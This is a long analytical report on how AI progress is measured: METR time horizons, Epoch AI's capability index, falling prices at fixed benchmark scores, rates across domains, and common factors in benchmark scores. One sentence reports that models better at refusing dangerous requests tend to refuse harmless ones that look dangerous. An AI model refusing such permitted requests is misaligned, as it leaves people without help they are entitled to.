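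The times humans take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 29 per cent of the 228 tasks in METR's suite had no valid measured time, so the suite uses an expert's estimate for those tasks. The times also depend on who does the task. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as contractors on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code.

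These problems affect the level of the curve more than its slope. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor as well, and the improvement rate does not change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

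An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For instance, if METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks, it would understate how long those tasks take and make progress look slower. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

Changing the task suite may also have changed the slope. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original suite and the enlarged one. A doubling on the old suite corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with an interval from just over 2-fold to 2.6-fold. METR (2026) found exactly the same long-run doubling time with either suite, but its comparison reused the old estimates for the three earliest models, which makes agreement more likely.

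Even with perfect timings, multiplying human time by the same factor need not add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how AI difficulty rises with human time, and their statistical model predicted held-out results better than METR's. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model family's underlying ability improved steadily, its progress would appear to accelerate as its horizon passed through that range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in measured horizons.

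METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have answers that a program can score. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A constant gap between clean and messy work would not affect the rate of improvement. But developers can train models directly on tasks that can be scored automatically, so the gap may be growing. In one open-ended test in the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

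Even if METR fixed all of this, horizon hours would still not add up the way dollars do. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide the problems among themselves and work in parallel. A model whose horizon doubles can do a harder kind of task, but there is no obvious sense in which it does twice as much.

### One scale from many benchmarks

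The research group Epoch AI takes a different approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues describe the underlying model:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope α_b, fitted separately for each benchmark, determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

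Overlapping results connect two benchmarks even when few models have been tested on both. An example has three models and two benchmarks, with the old benchmark's difficulty set at 0 and both benchmarks' slopes set at 1.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not tested | 73% | 4 |

On this curve, a score of 88 per cent means a capability two units above the benchmark's difficulty, so B's capability is 2. B's 27 per cent on the new benchmark puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which is therefore 3. C is one unit above that, at 4. A and C never took the same test, but they can be placed on one scale because B took a test in common with each.

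C's estimated lead over B depends heavily on the benchmarks' slopes. If the new benchmark's slope were 2 instead of 1, the same scores would put its difficulty at 2.5 and C's capability at 3, halving C's lead. Another model that took both tests could show which slope is right. If its capability were 1, it would score 12 per cent on the new benchmark with a slope of 1, and 5 per cent with a slope of 2. Noise can easily hide a difference that small, so the index needs many overlapping results away from the floor and ceiling.

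Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They suspect they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well. Epoch AI gives an index value only to models with at least four benchmark results, and new data can change existing values.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which looks like a 15 per cent improvement. Subtracting 100 from every value would make it a 67 per cent improvement without changing any predicted score. Progress on the index therefore has to be stated in points per year, not per cent.

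Even the plotted capability estimates depend on the curve assumed to relate capability to benchmark scores. On the S-curve, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 73 to 88. On a straight line that stops at 0 and 100, the first gain is about 50 per cent larger than the second. Ho and colleagues found that both shapes fitted the data about equally well. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the data would determine little beyond the order of the models.

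The average trend is more stable than this suggests. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped some benchmarks at random, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95 per cent of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Adding sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42. These checks do not test for a bias that most benchmarks share, such as an emphasis on mathematics and reasoning.

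The index also correlates closely with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85). When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so a straight line on the index and an exponential curve in hours can show the same progress. The agreement between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both rely heavily on technical tasks with checkable answers.

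### The price of a fixed score

Fixing the capability and tracking its price gives a closer match to a classic cost curve. An analyst chooses a benchmark and a score, say 80 per cent, and records the lowest price in dollars at which any model reaches that score at each date. The task stays the same, and when the price halves, the same budget buys twice as many runs of the test.

The price has to cover the whole task. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and models differ in how many tokens they use for the same task. If a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 to answer a question, the answer costs 20 cents. If a newer model costs $2 per million tokens but uses 150,000, the answer costs 30 cents. The price per token has fallen by 80 per cent, but the price of an answer has risen by half.

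Some problems with measuring progress in earlier technologies also apply to AI. A price can fall because sellers accept lower profits, as Chinese makers of solar modules did. The product sold under the same name can also change, as television sets did. Similarly, a cheap AI model trained to do well on one benchmark may reach the required score without matching the older model's wider ability. Using several benchmarks, or questions that developers have not seen, would reduce that risk.

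A more basic limit is that a performance level has a price only once some model has reached it, so each curve starts when a model first reaches the chosen score. The curve can help forecast when today's best performance will be cheap, but it cannot by itself forecast when better performance will arrive.

Ho and colleagues' estimates of training efficiency show why. They track the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed capability, which resembles a fixed-score price but leaves out the cost of running the model. Their equation is

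C = k · ln F + b

where F is the computing power used in training, k is the gain in capability from each unit of ln F, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by 0.297 a year and k is 0.168, the computing power needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. To turn that saving back into a gain in capability, a forecaster needs k, and the estimates of k from three families of models ran from 0.12 to 0.20. With the same sixfold saving, the yearly gain could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.35 units.

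The reduction in computing power is hard to measure. When Ho and colleagues looked directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less computing power, they found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, depending on the capability level, and considered the method quite unreliable. Short gaps between releases can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation, a rate that would amount to a 244-million-fold reduction over a year.

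### An audit of the records

In an audit covering evidence up to 12 August 2026, Costa tried to link computing power to capability but found too few systems with data on both. Of 62 selected AI systems, only seven had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. Nagy and colleagues, by comparison, had production and cost data for all 62 of their technologies.

The gaps differ between open-weight and closed systems. Costa had estimates of training computation but no time horizons for the 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems lacked a computation estimate, including every one released in 2026. Costa's selection explains part of this pattern, since METR's log lists measurements of several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. But if developers of the strongest closed models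 keep their computing power secret, the missing systems will differ systematically from the ones in the data.

Too few models have scores on both the old and new benchmarks to detect moderate distortions, either. With six or seven models in common, Costa could reliably detect only changes of scale of about 25 per cent or more. Detecting a 10 per cent change would take roughly 23 to 31 models. Switching benchmarks could therefore easily create an apparent acceleration of 10 or 20 per cent.

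METR supplied 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results. A flaw in METR's tasks or human completion times would affect many of these results together, so they are not 52 independent checks on AI progress. Costa chose systems partly for an analysis that needed METR's data, so METR's share would probably be lower in a broader collection.

### Which comparisons with technology hold up

The price of reaching a fixed score can be compared with the cost records of other technologies, using the same calculations for rates and volatilities. The late start of each AI curve is not a special problem, because the other records also begin only once there is something to sell.

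Comparing doubling times for time horizons with those for transistors is much more doubtful. Doubling every 196 days is an improvement rate of 1.29 a year, against 0.50 for transistors in Farmer and Lafond's data. But measuring capability by the square root of the horizon would halve the AI rate, and there is no strong reason to prefer hours, because horizon hours cannot be meaningfully added together. The figures therefore do not show that AI is improving faster than transistors did.

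Comparisons in calendar time are safer because they depend less on the choice of scale. In late 2025, the ten best models on Ho and colleagues' scale were within about 0.2 units of one another. With progress of 0.55 units a year, that is a gap of about four months, and it would still be four months if Epoch AI multiplied every value by ten. Such rescaling also leaves forecast errors unchanged when they are expressed in years early or late, or divided by volatility as in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts. A nonlinear change of scale would alter these results, but usually not much over a short stretch.

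Volatility needs more care, because AI measurements are much noisier than prices. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. If those errors were independent from one year's best model to the next, they would produce a measured volatility of about 0.50 even if progress were perfectly steady, compared with 0.15 for solar modules. METR's errors are partly shared between models, so the real effect is smaller.

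Farmer and Lafond's formula would also treat this noise as shocks that accumulate. With five past changes and a five-year forecast, it would give an error factor of 4.9, but the correct factor would be 2.2 if progress is steady and measurement errors are independent. A forecaster who applies the formula to time horizons should therefore first estimate the measurement error and remove it from the volatility.

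## How different are the rates of progress between AI domains?

Researchers have measured AI progress on a common scale in only a few domains. Among these, AI has improved quickly at mathematics, science questions, software and computer use, at rates that differ by no more than about a factor of three. Tesla's self-driving system has improved at about a fifth of the typical rate for those four domains.

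The widest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), which estimated 50 per cent time horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks and separately estimated one for Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system.

Where results were public for individual tasks, or for groups of easy, medium and hard tasks, METR fitted the same kind of logistic curve it uses for its own suite, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. But most published scores are overall percentages, and a single percentage can't determine both a horizon and a slope, so METR used the average slope from its own suite and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. It then drew a trend through the record-setting models.

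The human times are rougher than those in METR's own suite. For *MATH*, a set of competition problems, one of the researchers, Thomas Kwa, timed himself on a sample of 28 and got 24 right. For programming puzzles, the study assumed typical times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard ones.

METR used a different method for driving. It started with the average distance between disengagements, when the system stops driving and the human takes over, using data that a website collected from Tesla owners. METR converted distance into time at 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures arrive at a constant rate, with k minutes between them on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is exp(−t/k). This equals 50 per cent when t = k · ln 2, so the horizon is about 69 per cent of the average time between failures.

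| Domain | Time horizon, March 2025 | Doubling time | Improvement rate (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science questions, software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | 1.4 to 4.2 |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar | similar |
| Tesla self-driving | not comparable | about 20 months | 0.4 |

Time horizons grew at least exponentially in every domain for which METR could estimate a trend. The horizons METR measured are long out of date, so the useful results are the growth rates and the gaps between domains.

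### A constant lag and a widening gap

Computer use means operating a desktop or website as a person would. A fiftyfold gap in time horizon is log₂ 50, or 5.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use was about 23 months behind mathematics and software. This estimate is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the exact size of the gap. Gaps of 40 and 100 times give lags of 21 and 27 months, while a fiftyfold gap with doubling times of two and six months gives lags of 11 and 34 months.

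If the rates are equal, computer use will reach the other domains' March 2025 level in early 2027 and will still be two years behind them.

Self-driving is different because its rate of progress is lower. In a domain with a four-month doubling time, the horizon doubles three times a year, while the horizon of Tesla's system doubled 0.6 times a year, so self-driving would need five years to match one year of progress in the faster domain. The ratio between their horizons grows by 2.4 doublings, or a factor of about 5, every year. Over five years at these rates, the faster domain's horizon would grow about 33,000-fold and Tesla's eightfold.

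A doubling of the horizon also means something different for driving. Two hours of driving is much like two one-hour drives, so doubling the horizon means halving the failure rate, whereas a two-hour programming task is usually harder than two one-hour tasks. We can allow for this by comparing how fast failures become rarer on a task of fixed length. With METR's average slope, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by about 1.8, so three doublings a year improve the odds about sixfold. On a short drive, 0.6 doublings a year cut the chance of failure by a factor of only 1.5. In natural logarithms these rates are 1.8 and 0.42 a year, so progress in driving is still more than four times slower.

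The larger problem is that the driving figure covers only Tesla's system. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead, but Waymo does not publish the data needed for the same calculation. Tesla owners may also use the system mainly where they trust it. If they began using it in harder conditions as it improved, their reports would understate its progress.

### How the method can create a difference

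For some benchmarks, METR borrowed the slope that describes how strongly success depends on task length, and an error in that slope can change the estimated doubling time by a factor of two. Suppose that every task in a benchmark takes people ten minutes, and that the best score rises from 20 to 80 per cent in a year. The odds of success rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. With the borrowed slope, this rise takes 4.6 doublings of the horizon, so the doubling time is 2.6 months. If success depends twice as strongly on task length, the same rise takes only 2.3 doublings, and the doubling time is 5.2 months. An error in the slope alone could therefore produce most of the range from two to six months.

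METR checked how much this mattered by applying the cruder method to domains where it also had detailed results. On its own software suite, the two methods usually gave horizons within 25 per cent of each other. But on competition mathematics, science questions and programming puzzles, the cruder data or method gave a faster trend. This was probably because the cruder data for mathematics lacked some models from early 2024, and because the true slope for programming puzzles was much steeper than the borrowed one.

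This casts some doubt on the finding that computer use has kept pace. METR had no task-level results for computer use, and calls its estimate for *OSWorld*, the desktop benchmark, highly uncertain. If that estimate was biased in the same direction, computer use was improving more slowly than the other domains, and its two-year lag was growing.

Some domains do not fit on the scale. METR considered using the length of a video as the task length for video understanding, but longer videos were barely harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 per cent of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67.4 per cent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which reflects the choice of scale more than the model's ability. METR then ran a smaller model on 3,000 questions for which the length of the relevant footage was known,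 and found no clear effect of length there either. The price paid for freelance programming jobs also did not help predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed at them.

### Separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

Epoch AI publishes versions of its capability index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them to compare rates of progress between domains, because the method scales each version to the general index. If every company's models improved twice as fast at mathematics as at software, the two rescaled indices would still rise at about the same pace.

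The indices can show which models are unusually strong in a domain *compared with other models*. A score of 160 in mathematics means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude models have tended to be stronger in software engineering and weaker in mathematics than their general scores would suggest. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since two recent versions had mathematics scores within a point of their general scores.

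These differences can distort a forecast based on a single company's models. Claude's mathematics scores may have risen faster than its general scores because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, even if the best mathematics score from any company was rising no faster than before. A forecast for a whole domain should therefore track the best score from any company.

Another approach is to put people on the same scale as the models. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits capability into four dimensions and enters nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, as additional test-takers. On its "fluid intelligence" dimension, models have probably passed average people, and a straight-line trend would carry them past the top groups in 2027 and 2028. Including people allows a comparison between domains that rescaling does not affect, which is how long models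 take to go from average to expert level in each. The answers are still fragile, because in four of the ten runs the statistical model placed the human groups differently, which moved the dates by between a few months and several years.

### The price of a fixed score, by domain

Prices avoid the problem of comparing hours of programming with hours of driving. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, which gives the cost of the whole test. Then they fitted

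log(cost) = a + b · log-odds(score) + c · t

where t is time in years and c is the yearly change in log cost at a constant score. Their main results use only models that improved on earlier ones in score or price.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games over about three years, and records the cheapest way to reach each score at each date.

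| Source | Domain | Yearly fall in price | Improvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 2.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Science questions | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Software | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) | 1.5 |
| Roodman and Bye | Mathematics | 16- to 19-fold | 2.8 to 2.9 |
| Roodman and Bye | Game puzzles | 7- to 10-fold | 1.9 to 2.3 |
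| Roodman and Bye | All five benchmarks | 13-fold | 2.6 |

The brackets give 90 per cent intervals. The interval for software, based on 13 data points, runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall, which is too wide to show whether software is different.

Mathematics comes out fastest in both studies, but Gundlach and colleagues' intervals for mathematics and science overlap heavily. If we treat the two estimates as independent, two domains with the same true rate would show a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The gap also disappears when Gundlach and colleagues restrict the same analysis to open-weight models, with yearly falls of 4.7-fold for mathematics and 4.6-fold for science. They regard open-weight prices as a better guide to technical progress, since any company can host these models and competition keeps profit margins low. On that reading, the extra fall in mathematics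 came largely from margins. (When they include open-weight models that did not improve on earlier ones, mathematics is ahead again, at 2.7-fold against 1.2-fold.)

The rate depends more on the score chosen than on the domain. Within the science benchmark, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that an earlier Epoch AI analysis by Cottier and colleagues (2025) found an even wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the score. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures to counting all the tokens a model uses, starting a year later and including far more models.

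Much of this variation may reflect how recently models first reached each score. Roodman and Bye found that the price of achieving a newly reached score falls by 66 per cent a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32 per cent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that a company can charge a premium while few competitors match its model, but loses it as more catch up. In their example of the early phase, scoring 75 per cent on *GPQA Diamond*, a test of doctoral-level science, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, using an OpenAI model. Just under 18 months later, the price had fallen 725-fold. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, it would have fallen only about 47-fold.

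As a score ages, the rate drops from 4.3 to 1.5 a year in logarithms, a larger difference than the one between mathematics and games. An analyst who happens to compare recently reached scores in one domain with older scores in another could therefore find a large difference in rates even if prices in both domains follow exactly the same path.

The price of reaching any fixed score fell, but the cost of running the best models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year because these models were larger and did more reasoning before they answered. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, with cost held constant, scores on science questions would have improved at about half the observed rate. Rising costs made much less difference in mathematics and software. Two domains can therefore have the same trend in their best scores even though one depends much more on growing budgets, and that domain would slow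 down more if spending stopped growing.

### AI prices and earlier technologies

A thirteenfold yearly fall in AI's price is an improvement rate of 2.6, compared with 0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, and 0.50 for transistors. Roodman and Bye say AI's price is falling four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as that of computing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. These multiples must be ratios of logarithmic rates, because if they were ratios of the factors by which prices fall each year, the factor for batteries would be 13/18, which is below 1 and would mean batteries had become more expensive. The multiples imply rates of 0.64 for DNA sequencing, 0.43 for computing and 0.14 for batteries.

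AI has improved three times as fast as DNA sequencing by Farmer and Lafond's figure and four times as fast by Roodman and Bye's. The ratio is nine using Triulzi and Magee's older sequencing record, which gives a rate of 0.29.

The AI records cover only a few years, and a volatile technology can improve unusually fast for a few years by chance. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line gives a volatility of 0.66 for a technology that improves at 0.84 a year. Allowing for the correlated shocks in their model, the technology's average rate over three years has a standard error of about 0.48. An average of 2.6 over three years would be more than three standard errors above its long-run rate, so chance is a poor explanation for AI's lead.

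The measured rate depends on which price is tracked. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so buyers get the full benefit of the falling price only if they switch whenever a cheaper one appears. Zhu instead built a price index for the whole market in text and code services, using 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale fitted to benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell at a rate of 0.51 a year (95 per cent interval 0.11 to 0.89), almost exactly the rate for transistors.

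New models accounted for all of the decline in that index. The prices of models already on sale fell at only 0.07 a year. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when major new models appeared. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

Zhu's figure is also sensitive to the benchmarks behind the capability scale. Six of the ten benchmarks that hold the scale together showed signs that their questions may have leaked into training data. Dropping those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it lowered the rate by 0.40 to 0.51 a year under two of the three ways of handling measurement error. The price *per completed task* would be closer to what Roodman and Bye measure, and Zhu could not establish that it declined. But the per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest for their performance in Epoch AI's data, so this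 result does not contradict the thirteenfold figure.

Some of the fall in AI prices could also come from investors funding companies' losses. I trust the claim that the cheapest way to reach a given score has fallen in price faster than any technology in Farmer and Lafond's data. I am much less confident that AI services as a whole have, or that the price of reaching a particular score will keep falling at 2.6 a year. Two years after models first reach a score, 1.5 a year is a better guide.

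### How much of the spread is real?

The differences among mathematics, science questions and software could be mostly noise. If five benchmarks had the same true rate and each estimate was typically wrong by a factor of 1.6, the fastest would on average appear about three times as fast as the slowest, which is the range METR found. Errors of that size are plausible because the choice of slope alone can change a rate by a factor of two.

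Mathematics may be an exception. It is the fastest domain in both price studies, and in METR's data a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, had a doubling time of about three months. But these results are not independent, because both METR and Gundlach and colleagues used Epoch AI's results on mock AIME questions, and Roodman and Bye also work with Epoch AI. If mathematics is faster, it is probably by well under a factor of two.

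Errors of the same size would not explain the low rate for self-driving, because a rate one-fifth that of a domain with a four-month doubling time would be more than three standard deviations away. The low rate for Tesla's system is probably real, but a single product is weak evidence about driving, and weaker evidence about robots or physical work in general.

Even if all of the measured differences were real, the rates for computer-based domains would differ by a factor of only about three. Rates for the 48 slower, more ordinary technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data range from 0.01 to 0.12, a factor of twelve. But the AI domains are not a random sample. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes it easier to train models on them, and METR thinks it plausible that people design benchmarks for domains where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing,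 the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that these benchmarks do not test. The spread across all work is therefore likely to be wider than across the domains with data, and the missing domains are more likely to be slow than fast.

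## Do AI domains follow separate trends or one shared trend?

Mathematics, software and the other domains in which researchers test language models share much of their progress. Even among models released at about the same time, one that does better in one domain usually does better in the others. The domains may still improve at different rates, and the evidence hardly covers driving or robots.

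### Three hypotheses

One equation covers the main possibilities:

capability(j,t) = a(j) + b(j) · g(t) + u(j,t)

Here j is a domain, t is the date, and g(t) is the common factor, an underlying quantity that affects all the domains. Each domain has a fixed offset a(j), positive or negative, a sensitivity b(j) to g, and a component u(j,t) of its own.

Perhaps all domains share one trend with fixed lags. In that case, b is the same for every domain and u is only brief noise. If g rises by one unit a year, b is 1, and mathematics has a head start of two units over computer use, then computer use stays two years behind for as long as g keeps rising at that rate.

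Or the domains may respond to the shared trend, g, with different strengths, b. If b is 1 for mathematics and 0.5 for computer use, the gap between them widens by half a unit every year. A forecaster who knows g can still predict both.

Alternatively, each domain's u may accumulate its own shocks, like the random walk in Farmer and Lafond's model, and perhaps have its own drift. If u has a volatility of 0.3 in each domain and the shocks are independent, the gap between two domains after five years has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2 × √5, or 0.95 units. A two-year lag could easily become one year or three in that time.

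| Hypothesis | Gap between two domains | If g slows to half its pace |
|---|---|---|
| Shared trend, fixed lags | Constant | Both domains slow by half, and the lag in years doubles |
| Shared trend, different strengths | Widens or narrows in step with g | Both domains slow by half, and so does the change in the gap |
| Separate wandering trends | Drifts unpredictably | Each domain slows only as far as it depends on g |

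These can all be partly true at once, so the practical question is how large each term is.

We can't tell whether domains share a trend while progress is steady. If the shared trend g rises by one unit a year, a domain with b = 0.5 and no drift of its own follows the same path as a domain with b = 0 and its own drift of 0.5. (Time and production are hard to separate in Sahal's algebra for the same reason.) The difference appears only when the pace changes. Suppose mathematics speeds up from one unit a year to two. If software speeds up from 0.5 to 1 at the same time, the two probably share a trend, but if software stays at 0.5, it probably has its own.

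The ideal data would therefore be several years of best scores in each domain, measured on fixed scales and covering at least one change in the rate of progress. Telling equal strengths from unequal ones also requires a scale that is comparable across both domains, which is rare in AI.

### Most benchmarks rank models in a similar order

Researchers instead have scores for many models on several benchmarks each. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 if models rank in the same order on both benchmarks and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in coding is thus almost as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as to its rank on another coding test. Some of these comparisons involve only five models.

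Principal-component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then repeats this for the remaining variation. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half of the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it is close to a plain average of the benchmark scores.

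The second component was only about as large as random data would produce. It gives positive weight to tests in which a model acts as an agent, for example by operating a desktop, and negative weight to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

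Scores from other collections of models also have one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that accounts for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found one that accounts for 90 per cent across 19 models and five benchmarks. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because even if the scores are unrelated, the first component must account for at least 20 per cent of the variance with five benchmarks but could account for less than 3 per cent with forty.

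The broadest of these comparisons is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the analysis. Reasoning tests correlated about as strongly with knowledge tests as with other reasoning tests. Of the four kinds of capability examined, only summarisation was distinct from the others. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

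Two other results from the same data help interpret such correlations. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared scoring format predicted a high correlation better than a shared subject did, especially when another AI model graded the answers. Scores can also be negatively correlated. Models that are better at refusing dangerous requests tend to be worse at answering harmless ones that look dangerous, and Desai and colleagues' method clearly detected this.

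### Anything that rises over time will correlate

Test scores from models released years apart will show a common factor even if the domains improve for unrelated reasons. If eight such models took tests in mathematics and drawing, for example, the later models would tend to score higher on both.

| System | Year | Mathematics | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 2023 | 25 | 35 |
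| C | 2023 | 35 | 25 |
| D | 2023 | 35 | 35 |
| E | 2025 | 55 | 55 |
| F | 2025 | 55 | 65 |
| G | 2025 | 65 | 55 |
| H | 2025 | 65 | 65 |

Within each year, the correlation between mathematics and drawing is zero. Of the two systems better at mathematics, one is better at drawing and the other is worse. But across all eight systems the correlation is 0.90, and one principal component accounts for 95 per cent of the variance. The rank correlation is 0.80, slightly higher than Epoch AI's median for benchmarks in the same category.

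The usual significance test doesn't guard against this, because it compares the components with those in shuffled data, and shuffling destroys the trend over time along with every other pattern. The eight systems would pass it easily. Subtracting each year's average from the scores does help, because it brings the correlation back to zero.

*Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) showed that when many unrelated series wander over time, a few components account for nearly all of the variation, and standard criteria wrongly indicate a few common factors. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) gives an example with 100 independent series, half of them random walks and half pure noise. With 100 observations of each series, three components appear to account for 38 per cent of the variance.

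Onatski and Wang advise always repeating the analysis on the changes from one date to the next, because two unrelated random walks can look alike in their levels even though their changes are unrelated. For AI, this would mean checking whether the best mathematics score and the best software score tend to jump in the same half-year. Three years of data give only six half-yearly changes, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Comparing individual models provides far more data but reintroduces the time trend.

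Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. The benchmarks with the widest range of release dates will therefore tend to correlate most strongly. Epoch's time-horizon data, for example, run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, while one of its other benchmarks covers only models released since December 2024.

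### What remains among models of the same date

Three studies removed a shared trend and examined what remained. Krakauer and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, each fitted a line to every benchmark's scores against release date, then analysed how far each model was above or below the line. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, instead removed the effect of model size, using open models' results on 19 kinds of task.

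| Study | Trend removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

This step left nothing in the example of mathematics and drawing, but most of the common factor survives in the real data. All ten of Krakauer's correlations stayed positive, though their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The size of the reduction is uncertain, as Zhu's 95 per cent interval for it runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

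Zhu also tried to predict models' scores on four benchmarks based on paid work and tool use, holding out one benchmark at a time. Release timing and model scale explained 46 per cent of the variance. A model's average score on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77 per cent, and three separate factors explained 81 per cent. A model's other scores are therefore much more informative than its release timing and scale, and their average captures most of that information. The small advantage of three factors reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

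Adjusting for time with a straight line doesn't fully remove a trend that curves, so some of the remaining correlation could still come from time. Models released at the same time also differ in size and cost. A company's cheap model is usually worse at nearly everything than its flagship from the same month, and this alone creates a common factor.

The effect of size is useful to a forecaster because it indicates that larger models do better in many domains at once, so b is positive in all of them. But it is only indirect evidence about the best models, which are all large and expensive. Scores in two domains could distinguish small models from large ones equally well, even if the best scores in those domains rise at different rates.

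### Has the common factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the shared trend has weakened. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance on five benchmarks. Among seven released between April and September 2024, it accounted for 77 per cent. He attributes the decline to companies trying more varied designs, after a period when they all mainly built larger versions of the same one. If he is right, u has become more important and the record of one domain is now a worse guide to another.

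The evidence for a decline is weak. The two shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.89 and 0.72. For any one pair of benchmarks, a difference that large between two groups of seven models could easily arise by chance. The earlier group also spans about twice as much time, so the shared time trend inflates its correlations more. Krakauer's lowest figure, 64 per cent for models since September 2024, comes from only four models, and he acknowledges that it can't establish a second factor.

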